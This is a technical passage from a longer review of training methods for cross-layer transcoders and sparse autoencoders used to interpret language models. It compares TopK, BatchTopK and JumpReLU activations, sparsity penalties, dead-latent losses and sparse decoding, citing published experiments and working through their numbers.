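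Draye and colleagues used the same recipe for two models but very different values of λ, 2 for GPT-2 and 12 for Llama 3.2 1B. The mean L0 was 10.0 for GPT-2 and 22.5 for Llama, and both CLTs explained about 75% of the variance. If these L0 values are averages per layer, as the good reconstruction suggests, they amount to 120 and 360 active latents per token.

Anyone using a published CLT needs to know which activation function it was trained with, because the same weights can explain almost nothing with the wrong one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, whose releases do not specify the activation function. For the Llama CLT, TopK gave an FVU of 0.15 and ReLU gave 0.99, so the CLT was almost certainly trained with TopK.

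### The joint report of August 2025

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, compares several of these choices. The researchers trained transcoders on GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens each and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts.

JumpReLU performed best for CLTs, slightly ahead of ReLU, both with a tanh penalty. Both needed careful tuning because λ, the constant c inside the tanh and the learning rate interact, and bad combinations left many latents dead. TopK needed less tuning, and the report calls it a solid alternative.

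Their standard TopK chose the same number of latents in every layer, which could explain why it performed worse than JumpReLU. The rest of their evidence does not clearly support this explanation. JumpReLU can also give different layers different numbers of latents in per-layer transcoders, but there it performed about as well as TopK. On Llama 3.2 1B, TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU all performed similarly.

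The joint report also mentions a "global" TopK over all layers and a BatchTopK version. Lindsey and colleagues described early results as competitive with TopK applied to each layer but gave no figures. The idea behind Cross-Layer TopK therefore predates the November 2026 paper, whose contribution is a systematic comparison.

Researchers usually prune an attribution graph after building it. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues found that neither very sparse training nor very heavy pruning worked best alone. They recommend training with about 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the final graph should contain, which means a total L0 of 200 to 400 for a graph with 40 latents per token.

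### Cross-Layer TopK, step by step

Cross-Layer TopK sets one budget of K latents for each token and lets training divide it among the layers. In the main experiment of Zhuo and colleagues, each of the 36 layers had 32,768 latents and K was 360, an average of 10 per layer. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. Each layer's encoder computes its pre-activations, 1,179,648 in total.
2. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.
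3. Each latent gets a score, which is its activation multiplied by the joint norm of its decoder vectors.
4. The method pools the scores from all layers and selects the 360 largest.
5. The selected latents keep their activations, and all others become zero.
6. Each selected latent writes to its own layer and all later ones.

The loss is the squared error summed over layers plus an auxiliary term for dead latents, with no sparsity penalty. Every token has the same total number of active latents, but one token may use most of them in early layers and another in middle layers. The selection does not depend on other tokens, so the same rule works in training and on a single prompt.

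A shared budget, however, makes the layers depend on one another in a way that they do not in the original transformer, where layer 1 finishes before layer 2 starts. In the two-layer example with a budget of four, suppose the two largest values in layer 2 rise from 2 and 0.5 to 3.5 each. The layer-1 latent with a value of 3 then drops out, even though layer 1's input has not changed.

The pooled ranking is a problem when the CLT runs in place of the MLPs. The active latents in layer 1 must be known before the inputs to later layers can be computed, but the ranking requires pre-activations from those later layers. A JumpReLU CLT avoids this because each latent has its own fixed threshold. An attribution graph built from the original model's activations also avoids it, since all the pre-activations are available at once.

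### The comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base

Zhuo and colleagues compared four methods, training each on 3.2 billion tokens. They measured the graph scores on 100 prompts, chosen so that the next token was fairly rare and did not appear in the prompt.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
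| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | Not given | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

During training, before fixed thresholds replaced batch selection, Cross-Layer BatchTopK had an L0 of 360, an FVU of 26.98% and 3.0% dead latents.

The two TopK rows give the clearest evidence, because those methods differ only in how they select latents. Pooling the layers lowered FVU by 0.57 percentage points and raised the replacement score by 0.04. In the paper's scaling results for Cross-Layer TopK, FVU was proportional to k<sup>−0.13</sup>, where k is the average number of active latents per layer. By that rule, pooling lowers FVU about as much as using 17% more active latents would. This is a useful but moderate improvement, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much the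 figures vary by chance.

FVU and replacement score rank the methods differently. JumpReLU has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths through the graph. Cross-Layer TopK still has a higher replacement score with 20% fewer active latents.

### Which layers gained and which lost

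With the pooled budget, most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents each, peaking at 14.36 in layer 16. The number then fell steadily towards the end of the model, to 0.90 in layer 36. Across layers 5 to 27, the number of latents in a layer correlated at 0.85 with that layer's FVU under Per-Layer TopK, so the extra latents mostly went where reconstruction was hardest.

The early layers did not fit this pattern. Layer 3 received 13.8 latents although it was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues link this to the small extra penalty for writing to later layers. That small penalty also helps to explain why the last layers received few latents, since latents in earlier layers had already reconstructed part of the last layers' output.

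Cross-Layer TopK reconstructed 27 of the 36 layers better than Per-Layer TopK. The nine that got worse were the last nine. The changes were similar in size in both directions:

| Layers | Change in FVU from pooling, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 (largest gain) | −2.0 |
| 15 to 19 | −1.3 to −1.6 |
| 35 (largest loss) | +2.2 |

The gains outweigh the losses in average FVU, which weights all layers equally. But a researcher studying how the model produces its final wording may care most about the last layers, where the pooled CLT has very few latents to inspect.

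We also cannot tell from a lower average FVU whether early latents have merged work that the late layers only repeat, or have skipped a real step in those layers. Applying TopK within each layer does not prevent such skipping, but it does keep some late latents active.

Other CLTs divide their active latents somewhat differently. The JumpReLU CLT of Zhuo and colleagues also peaked in layer 16, but ranged much more widely, from 1.35 to 28.49 active latents per layer. In Lange and colleagues' CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer had by far the most. In an appendix to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, Google DeepMind's team says the number generally rises with depth and then drops sharply in the last few layers. All of these CLTs have low numbers near the end, but their early layers vary. It is hard to say why, because the models, penalties and scaling all differ.

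### Why BatchTopK lost latents at inference

Cross-Layer BatchTopK pools even more widely, over all layers and all tokens in a batch. During training, it had the lowest FVU in the comparison. After the switch to fixed thresholds, L0 fell from 360 to 289 and FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%.

The cause is the way Zhuo and colleagues estimated the thresholds. They used 1,000 batches and recorded each latent's smallest surviving activation in every batch where it fired, then averaged these minimums to set that latent's threshold. Latents tend to fire in bursts, so the estimate for a rare latent came only from the batches in which it was most active.

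Suppose, for simplicity, that batch selection keeps every activation above 1, and that a latent's surviving activations exceed 1 by an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 1. If the latent fires n times in a batch, its smallest surviving activation averages 1 + 1/n.

| Times the latent fires per batch | Estimated threshold | Share of its activations that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 37% |
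| 2 | 1.50 | 61% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 99% |

The correct threshold is 1 in every row, but the estimate is far too high for latents that fire only once or twice. Most of the latents in this CLT probably fired that rarely. A batch had 8,192 tokens with 360 active latents each, or about 2.9 million activations. The CLT had 1.18 million latents, so each fired an average of 2.5 times per batch.

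The smaller number of latents explains only part of the rise in FVU. The paper's scaling rule predicts an FVU of about 27.8% for a CLT trained for 289 active latents. The remaining 1.2 points or so probably arise because the thresholds removed latents that the CLT was trained to use, and removed rare ones most often.

#### A problem with the estimate

Zhuo and colleagues write that they followed the original BatchTopK procedure, but in that procedure Bussmann and colleagues estimated one threshold for the whole dictionary. The smallest of 2.9 million surviving activations lies almost exactly at the batch's cutoff, so a single threshold would have hardly any upward bias. In a CLT, the threshold would have to apply to the score instead of the raw activation, because training ranks latents by score. L0 should then stay close to 360 on similar text, but nobody has reported testing this on the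 Qwen CLT.

*Cross-Layer Coding* also starts with a threshold for each latent, but adds a correction:

1. Measure the average number of active latents in each layer under the original BatchTopK selection.
2. Convert the CLT to JumpReLU with the estimated thresholds.
3. In each layer, multiply all the thresholds by a common factor, and search for the factor that restores the original number.

The library's documentation says, without giving figures, that the corrected CLT often performs better than it did at the end of training. The correction restores the number of active latents in each layer, but not the balance among the latents within a layer. If a rare latent's threshold was twice as high as it should be and a common latent's was right, multiplying both by the same factor leaves the rare latent's threshold too high relative to the common one's.

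The failure is therefore not inherent to BatchTopK, but fixing it may not help much. Once layers share a budget of active latents, letting tokens share it too seems to add very little. Even during training, BatchTopK's FVU was only 0.09 points below Cross-Layer TopK's, and the comparison is slightly uneven because Zhuo and colleagues measured BatchTopK on training data and Cross-Layer TopK on held-out data.

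Batch selection also needs well-mixed batches, because otherwise tokens from a single text compete mainly with one another. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling the tokens gave much worse CLTs, while Lindsey and colleagues found in the joint report that it made training less stable but had little effect on final performance. EleutherAI's library computes activations during training and cannot shuffle them, so TopK suits it better than BatchTopK.

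### How strong was the JumpReLU baseline?

The comparison with JumpReLU is much less convincing than the one between the two TopK methods. Zhuo and colleagues did not use Anthropic's tanh penalty. They used a quadratic penalty on the distance from a target L0, of the kind in Gemma Scope 2, and it missed its target of 360 by 92 latents. Several other settings also differed from the recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025:

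| | JumpReLU baseline for Qwen3-8B-Base | Anthropic's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | Squared distance from a target L0 | Tanh of activation times decoder norm |
| Penalty coefficient | Rises during the first quarter of training | Rises throughout training |
| Bandwidth | 1 | 2 |
| Highest learning rate | 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | About 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> by default |

The baseline shared its learning rate and most other settings with the TopK methods. This keeps the comparison simple but disadvantages JumpReLU if it needs more tuning, as Lindsey and colleagues found in the joint report.

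Dead latents account for some of the baseline's high error. In the JumpReLU CLT, 41.2% of latents were dead, which left a much smaller working dictionary. The paper's other scaling rule, FVU proportional to m<sup>−0.16</sup> for m latents per layer, allows a rough estimate of the effect. A Cross-Layer TopK dictionary with 41.2% fewer latents, but with 452 active per token, should have an FVU of about 28.6%. The JumpReLU CLT had an FVU of 32.17%, so something else also raised its error, possibly poorly chosen settings.

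In the joint report's GPT-2 tests, JumpReLU with a tanh penalty did better than per-layer TopK, the opposite of the FVU result on Qwen. Cross-Layer TopK might still beat a well-tuned version of Anthropic's recipe, but the published experiments do not show whether it does. They do support pooling the layers when using TopK.

### Faster training with a fixed number of latents

Cross-Layer TopK can reduce the computation needed for training through sparse decoding, an advantage that does not depend on the JumpReLU baseline. Most of the arithmetic in training a CLT takes place in the decoders because there are so many of them. An ordinary matrix multiplication uses the decoder vectors of all 1.18 million latents for each token, although only 360 activations are nonzero. Sparse decoding looks up and adds only the decoder vectors of the active latents.

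A large CLT must also be split over many graphics processors (GPUs). In the usual arrangement, each GPU stores some of the latents and computes their contribution to every layer's output. The GPUs then have to exchange and add up full-length predictions for all the layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggested sparse decoding and a different way to split the decoder, but had not implemented either. Zhuo and colleagues did both:

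1. Each GPU stores the encoders for some of the latents and computes their scores.
2. It submits its K highest scores for each token. The overall top K must be among these, so the GPUs can find the exact cutoff without sharing every score.
3. The GPUs exchange the values and positions of the K selected latents.
4. Each GPU stores a slice of every decoder vector, and uses it to compute the same slice of the predictions.

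They timed a training step on 128 GPUs:

| Method | Time per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Usual arrangement | 1.025 s | 1.0× |
| New split, ordinary multiplication | 0.552 s | 1.9× |
| New split, separate look-up and addition | 0.436 s | 2.4× |
| New split, look-up and addition in one operation | 0.355 s | 2.9× |

The new split alone nearly halved the time, without reducing the arithmetic. By the paper's formulas, sparse decoding reduces operations per step about 56-fold at these settings. The actual speed-up is much smaller because the GPUs still have to run the encoders, read weights from memory and communicate.

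The speed of the look-up also depends on the software. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues timed five implementations of the same sparse multiplication, and their forward passes took between 0.84 and 8.35 seconds.

#### Sparse decoding with JumpReLU

Sparse decoding is simpler when the number of active latents is fixed. The program sends the same amount of data for every token, so it needs no padding and can use sparse decoding from the first training step. With JumpReLU, the number varies between tokens and is usually very high early in training, when sparse decoding can be slower than ordinary matrix multiplication.

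Draye and colleagues monitor L0 and switch to sparse decoding when it falls far enough. The best point to switch was about 20 active latents for a dictionary 8 times as wide as the model's vectors, 50 for one 16 times as wide and 100 for one 32 times as wide. Their Llama CLT had an L0 below 100 after a third of its training, so they could use sparse decoding for most of the run.

A program that processes only active latents would also lose part of JumpReLU's gradient in the backward pass, because the straight-through estimator gives a gradient to latents just below their thresholds. TopK doesn't have this problem, since only the selected latents receive a gradient from the reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues thought the gradient to latents below their thresholds might be unimportant but had not tested whether JumpReLU training works without it.

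Google DeepMind's team used a shortcut for BatchTopK that avoids searching for an exact cutoff. Each GPU selects the same number of latents from its own share of the dictionary, according to the appendix to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues. Every GPU holds latents from all layers, so the layers can still receive different numbers of active latents. But each GPU compares only its own latents, so one may drop a strong latent while another keeps a weaker one. The team had not yet established whether the time saved was worth this restriction.

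## Reaching the intended sparsity without dead latents

The researcher sets L0 directly with TopK, whereas with JumpReLU it depends on the penalty coefficient λ. A JumpReLU penalty that lowers L0 too quickly can leave much of the dictionary dead. In both cases, the researcher must first decide how many latents should be active.

### Choosing L0

Even a slightly low L0 can produce mixed latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five features, two of them active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average number of active latents. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and four of the latents each gained a component of the fifth feature. The component was positive if the latent's own feature and the fifth tended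 to occur together, and negative if they tended to occur apart. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could similarly contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because texts rarely mention both.

Mixing also makes decoder directions overlap, which gives researchers a way to look for the right L0 without knowing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs at several values of L0 and compute the average overlap between pairs of decoder vectors:

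$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

If two perpendicular latents each take on 0.3 of the same third feature, the cosine between them rises from 0 to about 0.08. In the toy model with 50 features, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, small groups of latents best predicted labels at the L0 the method selected. The search needs a separate training run for each L0, which is practical for an SAE but takes a lot of compute for a CLT.

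Published dictionaries cover a wide range:

| Dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|
| SAEs and per-layer transcoders of McDougall and colleagues, every layer | 10 and 100 |
| The same, at four selected layers | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Their crosscoders over four layers | 50 and 150 |
| Their CLTs | 50 and 150 |
| CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues | Low hundreds in total |
| CLT of Zhuo and colleagues | 360 in total |

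McDougall and colleagues do not say whether the CLT values are totals across layers, but their description of the training suggests that they are. If so, an L0 of 150 leaves an average of fewer than six active latents per layer in the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated 200 to 250 for a single layer of Gemma 2 2B.

These figures are not directly comparable, because one CLT latent can write to many layers and an MLP's output holds only part of what the residual stream contains. Still, the gap is large enough to matter. Ameisen and colleagues chose their L0 by which graphs they could interpret, but a small, readable graph can still consist of mixed latents.

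### Approaching the target from above

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether an SAE can recover from a wrong L0 early in training. Using the 50-feature toy model, they moved L0 linearly to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. The mixed latents that form at a low L0 seem to be a local minimum that training does not easily leave after L0 is corrected.

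Most published schedules approach the target L0 from above. Those that use a penalty usually raise λ from zero, so L0 starts high and falls. Anthropic raises λ over the whole of training, while McDougall and colleagues raise it over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens.

A long ramp gives latents time to learn useful directions before the penalty becomes strong, but the researcher sees the final L0 only at the end of training. Anthropic also lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training, while λ is still rising from 80% to 100% of its final value, so the dictionary has to adapt to the strongest penalties in ever smaller steps.

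With TopK, the equivalent is to lower k during training. Zhuo and colleagues started with 3,600 active latents per token and reduced this to 360 over the first quarter of training. At the start, ten times as many latents per token therefore receive a gradient, while their directions are still close to random. With sparse decoding, these early steps take more compute. Averaged over the run, each token has about 775 active latents, roughly twice the final number.

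A schedule can also have two stages. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train a TopK transcoder with k = 64 active latents at each layer to predict the next layer's residual stream. They then cut k to 32 and retrain each transcoder to predict which latents will be active in the next layer, and how strongly. They cut k because a transcoder with the same k could repeat its earlier predictions. The target changes at the same time as k, so their results do not show how much the smaller k contributes.

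#### Starting from single-layer dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues built their crosscoders and CLTs from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. Single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to run in parallel. McDougall and colleagues had used Matryoshka training, which trains the first part of a dictionary's list of latents to work as a smaller dictionary on its own, so they could take the first part of each layer's list and join these parts together.

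Simply joining them gave many redundant latents, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. The final method avoids this:

1. Start with the earliest layer and choose latents from the beginning of its list.
2. For each chosen latent, find the most similar latent in each later layer and cross it off. The measure of similarity is the dot product between the early latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector.
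3. Move to the next layer and choose from the latents that remain.
4. Set the target L0 to the sum of the chosen latents' L0 in their original dictionaries.
5. Train the joined dictionary while lowering the target to its final value over 50,000 steps.

The falling target in step 5 keeps training stable, since the joined dictionary starts with far more active latents than it should end with. For one crosscoder, McDougall and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors and their starting values fell during training but stayed fairly high. They take this as a sign that the single-layer latents were already close to what the crosscoder needed. It could also mean that training stayed near its starting point even if a better dictionary existed elsewhere.

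The similarity measure may also cause a problem for CLTs. A large dot product means that the early latent's output would activate the later latent. This happens when both represent the same concept, but also when the model uses one concept to compute another. In the second case, crossing off the later latent would remove a real step of the computation before joint training begins. Training could restore it, but a CLT's loss does little to encourage this if early latents can write the result directly.

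### Why a larger CLT can need a larger penalty

Ameisen and colleagues raised λ for their larger CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku because L0 otherwise grew with the number of latents. A likely reason is that a count-like penalty keeps a latent active whenever it reduces squared error by more than λ, and a larger dictionary has more latents that meet this threshold.

Suppose a small dictionary has four candidate latents on some token, which would remove 9, 4, 2 and 0.8 units of error. With λ = 1, three of them stay active. A larger dictionary adds two latents that would remove 1.5 and 1.2 units, so L0 rises to 5. Raising λ to just above 1.5 brings L0 back to 3.

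A larger dictionary can also lower L0, because it may have one specific latent where a smaller one needed a combination of several. Ameisen and colleagues gave larger CLTs more training steps and lower learning rates, so the growth of L0 on Haiku may not be due to size alone.

Zhuo and colleagues point out that the effects of dictionary size and sparsity are hard to separate if L0 changes whenever the dictionary grows. TopK avoids this problem because it keeps L0 fixed.

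### The quadratic L0 penalty

To aim at a particular L0, McDougall and colleagues replace the linear penalty with

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{\text{target}}}\left(\|a\|_0 - L_0^{\text{target}}\right)^2.$$

Its slope with respect to the number of active latents is

$$\frac{4\lambda\left(\|a\|_0 - L_0^{\text{target}}\right)}{L_0^{\text{target}}}.$$

The slope of the linear L0 penalty is always λ. McDougall and colleagues write that the two slopes roughly match when L0 is twice the target, but their formula gives 4λ there and makes the slopes equal at 1.25 times the target. This difference matters when reusing a λ from a linear penalty.

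For a target of 360, the slope changes as follows:

| L0 | Slope |
|---|---|
| 3,600 | 36λ |
| 720 | 4λ |
| 452 | 1.02λ |
| 378 | 0.2λ |
| 360 | 0 |

The reconstruction loss pushes in the opposite direction, because every useful latent lowers the error. At the target, the penalty has no slope and nothing offsets this push, so L0 settles at a higher value. If removing one more latent would raise the squared error by g, training stops at

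$$L_0 = L_0^{\text{target}}\left(1 + \frac{g}{4\lambda}\right).$$

This is what happened to Zhuo and colleagues' JumpReLU baseline, which had a target L0 of 360 but stalled at 452. With their final λ of 5, the slope at 452 is about 5.1. Holding L0 at 378 would take a λ of about 26. Alternatively, keeping λ at 5 and lowering the target to about 287 would give an L0 of 360. Both figures are rough because they assume a constant g, whereas g rises as the dictionary becomes sparser.

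A much larger λ can push thresholds up very fast at the start of training, even early in the ramp. Zhuo and colleagues' starting weights give pre-activations with a standard deviation of about 0.58, and their JumpReLU thresholds start at 0.03, so about 48% of the latents (some 565,000 out of 1.18 million) should fire on a typical token. The slope there is about 6,300λ, compared with 1.02λ at the end. They found that many latents died if L0 fell too quickly, so they still had to search for a suitable λ.

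The controller that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used in *SynthSAEBench* avoids the stall because it keeps raising λ while L0 is above the target. They started JumpReLU SAEs at λ = 1, without a ramp, and let the controller adjust λ immediately. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, they first raised λ over a third of training, then switched the controller on.

If the code applies the quadratic penalty to each token, as the formula suggests, it also discourages variation in the number of active latents per token, which JumpReLU and BatchTopK normally allow. For example, one token with 100 active latents and another with 620 average exactly 360, but each has a penalty of about 376λ. Applying the penalty to the batch average would avoid this.

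### Penalising latents that fire too often

An L0 penalty cannot distinguish one latent that fires on every token from 100 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens. Both add 1 to L0. To discourage the first arrangement, McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on the firing rate of each latent,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{tokens}} H(z_i - \theta_i),$$

where N is the number of tokens in the batch. The rates of all the latents add up to L0, so the straight-through estimator that trains the thresholds under an L0 penalty also works here.

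The second penalty must grow faster than a latent's firing rate, because a penalty proportional to the rate would only repeat the L0 penalty. For example, it could square each rate, though McDougall and colleagues may use a different form. With squaring, one latent that fires on half of all tokens would have a penalty of 0.25, while 50 latents that each fire on 1% would have a total penalty of 0.005.

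A strong version of McDougall and colleagues' penalty eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that rarer latents were slightly easier to interpret, which supports penalizing frequent ones. But some concepts, such as the past tense, are common, and a dictionary that cannot give such a concept one frequent latent has to divide it among several rarer ones.

### Reviving dead latents

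A dead latent receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead unless the loss includes a term for latents that do not fire. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries normally use different loss terms for this.

#### The TopK auxiliary loss

The method for TopK gives the dead latents a task of their own, which is to reconstruct what the active latents missed:

1. List the latents that have not fired for a set number of steps.
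2. Calculate the reconstruction error, e = y − ŷ.
3. Apply TopK to the dead latents only, so that the strongest of them become active.
4. Decode these latents with the usual decoder to get a prediction ê of the error.
5. Add α‖e − ê‖² to the loss, where α is a small coefficient.

Suppose the error on a token has a component of length 2 along a dead latent's decoder direction, and the latent's pre-activation is 0.5. The latent's part of the auxiliary loss is (2 − 0.5)², or 2.25, and the gradient raises its pre-activation on similar tokens. If the pre-activation rises enough to enter the ordinary top k, the latent is alive again and already helps reduce the error.

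For CLTs, Zhuo and colleagues pool the dead latents of all layers and select those with the highest scores on each token. The number selected always equals the main budget, so it also falls from 3,600 to 360 early in training. Each selected latent writes to its own layer and all later ones, and the loss sums the squared differences over the layers. They set α to 1/32.

The pooled selection uses the same norm-weighted scores as the main selection. Latents in early layers start with larger joint norms, so dead latents there are probably more likely to be selected than those in late layers. Even so, only 3.2% of all latents were dead at the end.

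#### The pre-activation loss

Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU uses a loss on every latent that does not fire:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \max(\theta_i - z_i,\, 0)\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

It works as follows:

1. On each token, measure how far each latent's pre-activation falls short of its threshold. If the latent fires, the shortfall is zero.
2. Multiply the shortfall by the decoder norm and the coefficient λ<sub>P</sub>, and add up the results.
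3. The gradient raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold, by an amount that does not depend on the size of the shortfall.
4. Once the latent fires on a token, the term disappears for that token and the reconstruction error takes over.

Anthropic's published formula uses the activation a<sub>i</sub> instead of the pre-activation z<sub>i</sub>. An inactive latent has zero activation, so this version would lower its threshold but could not change what the encoder detects. Anthropic probably meant the formula above, since it calls the term a "pre-act loss" and later implementations use the pre-activation.

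The coefficient has to be very small because most latents are inactive on almost every token. Anthropic uses 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. With that value, if a latent fires once in 100,000 tokens, the gradients from all the tokens where it is inactive add up to about 0.3 times its decoder norm.

Unlike the TopK auxiliary loss, this loss does not depend on the reconstruction error. It pushes every silent latent towards firing on every token, whether or not the latent would help there. It also pushes live latents towards firing on tokens where they should stay silent.

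Researchers have adapted the loss in several ways:

- **Per-layer transcoders.** *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* takes most of its JumpReLU settings from Anthropic but raises λ<sub>P</sub> tenfold, to 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. These transcoders trained on only 400 million tokens, so dead latents had less time to recover, which may be why they needed a stronger push.
- **CLTs with the joint norm.** Draye and colleagues sum the loss over all layers and replace the single decoder norm with the norm of all of a latent's decoder vectors together. With the starting weights that Ameisen and colleagues use, a first-layer latent in a 12-layer model begins with a joint norm about 3.5 times that of a last-layer latent. It therefore gets a push 3.5 times as strong.
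- **CLTs with a simpler formula.** *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) trains CLTs on vision transformers, which process images, and uses only the negative sum of all pre-activations.

The simpler formula keeps pushing latents' pre-activations up after they start to fire, and it brings back a form of the scaling loophole from the L1 penalty. If a latent's average pre-activation is positive, multiplying its encoder weights and threshold by 10 and dividing its decoder vectors by 10 lowers the loss without changing the output. In Anthropic's formula, the decoder norm cancels the change. A small coefficient may keep the effect minor in practice.

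The pre-activation loss does not always prevent dead latents. Zhuo and colleagues used it with Anthropic's coefficient in their JumpReLU baseline, and 41.2% of the latents still died. Only about 3% died in the TopK versions, but those versions also used a different loss for dead latents, so JumpReLU may not be the cause. A JumpReLU CLT can also use the TopK auxiliary loss, and testing that combination would show whether the activation function or the loss matters more.

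#### Starting with enough active latents

Anthropic also tries to prevent latents from dying. Before training, it runs a sample of the data through the encoder and sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of tokens, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active per token, whatever the dictionary size, and every latent has some tokens to learn from. Anthropic considers this initialization important.

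Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs have no encoder biases, so they cannot use this method directly. Setting each latent's starting threshold from a sample of the data would give the same firing rates. Their JumpReLU baseline would then start with about 10,000 active latents instead of about 565,000, and the quadratic penalty's initial slope would fall from about 6,300λ to 107λ.

### Comparing settings between recipes

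Bandwidths and thresholds depend on the scale of the data, so they can only be compared on a common scale. The last two rows of the table give the settings for vectors of length 1, assuming 4,096 entries per vector, as in Qwen3-8B. This means dividing by 64 where the recipe uses vectors of length √n.

| | Anthropic, January 2025 | McDougall and colleagues | JumpReLU baseline of Zhuo and colleagues |
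|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | Tanh | Quadratic L0 | Quadratic L0 |
| Final λ | 10 to 20 | Not given | 5 |
| λ rises from zero over | All of training | The first 50,000 steps | The first quarter of training |
| Scale of the vectors | Average length √n | Mean squared length 1, each layer separately | Average length √n, each layer's inputs and outputs separately |
| Bandwidth | 2 | 0.001 | 1 |
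| Initial threshold | 0.1 or 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Bandwidth at length 1 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Initial threshold at length 1 | 0.0016 or 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

Anthropic's initial threshold is ambiguous. The recipe defines t as the logarithm of the threshold and starts t at 0.1, which would make the threshold about 1.1, but 0.1 may refer to the threshold itself.

Conversion reduces the baseline's bandwidth from 1,000 times that of McDougall and colleagues to 16 times, and its initial threshold from 30 times theirs to about half. The coefficient λ needs converting too, because squared error grows with the square of the vectors' length. A λ of 5 in the baseline corresponds to about 0.0012 for vectors of length 1.

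Decoder norms complicate the comparison further. McDougall and colleagues keep every decoder vector at length 1, so a latent's pre-activation equals the size of the output it would write. In the baseline, the joint norm starts at about 0.58 for first-layer latents and 0.10 for last-layer latents. A bandwidth of 1 therefore covers a range of about 0.58 in output size for a first-layer latent but only 0.10 for a last-layer one, so a single bandwidth for the whole CLT is effectively a different setting in each layer.

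Ameisen and colleagues based their CLT training on the January 2025 recipe but changed some details, so the first column is only a starting point for reproducing their CLTs. *crosslayer transcoder* uses an initial threshold of 0.03 in its example configuration, the same as the Qwen baseline. Copying an initial threshold is safe only if the data have the same scale and the decoder vectors start at similar lengths.

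## Judging whether a change of objective helped

A lower reconstruction error doesn't prove that a dictionary has a better penalty or activation function. To test the objective alone, a researcher has to keep everything else the same: the model, layer, target, training text, number of latents and number of active latents. Few published comparisons do this.

### Five common confounds

- **Unequal L0.** More active latents lower the error under almost any rule, and Zhuo and colleagues compared a JumpReLU CLT with 452 active latents per token to TopK CLTs with 360.
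- **A poorly tuned baseline.** In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that pruned MLP neurons did worse than transcoders at preserving predictions until they trained a linear correction for the neurons.
- **Training-time selection reported as inference performance.** The BatchTopK CLT of Zhuo and colleagues had an FVU of 26.98% in training but 29.04% with the fixed thresholds that it needs at inference.
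- **Different rates of dead latents.** In the same comparison, 41.2% of the JumpReLU latents were dead, against about 3% of the TopK latents.
- **A single seed.** Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that DeepMind started every Gemma Scope SAE from the same random seed, so similarities between SAEs for neighbouring layers may partly reflect their shared starting weights.

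Researchers usually handle unequal L0 by training each method at several L0 values and comparing the curves. For example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. TopK explained 89.2% of the variance at an L0 of 64, and JumpReLU explained 88.4% at 58 and 90.2% at 93. A straight line between the two JumpReLU results gives about 88.7% at 64, so TopK's lead at equal L0 is roughly 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when JumpReLU is measured at 58.

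Comparing two methods at the same L0 can still favour one of them. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the overlap between decoder directions was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. If low overlap indicates the right L0, as they argue, the two methods may work best at different L0s.

Comparing two methods at the same settings is reasonable when they are nearly identical, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, where both crosscoders use BatchTopK with the same k. But L1, JumpReLU and TopK have different settings to tune, so it is fairer to give each method the same number of tuning runs.

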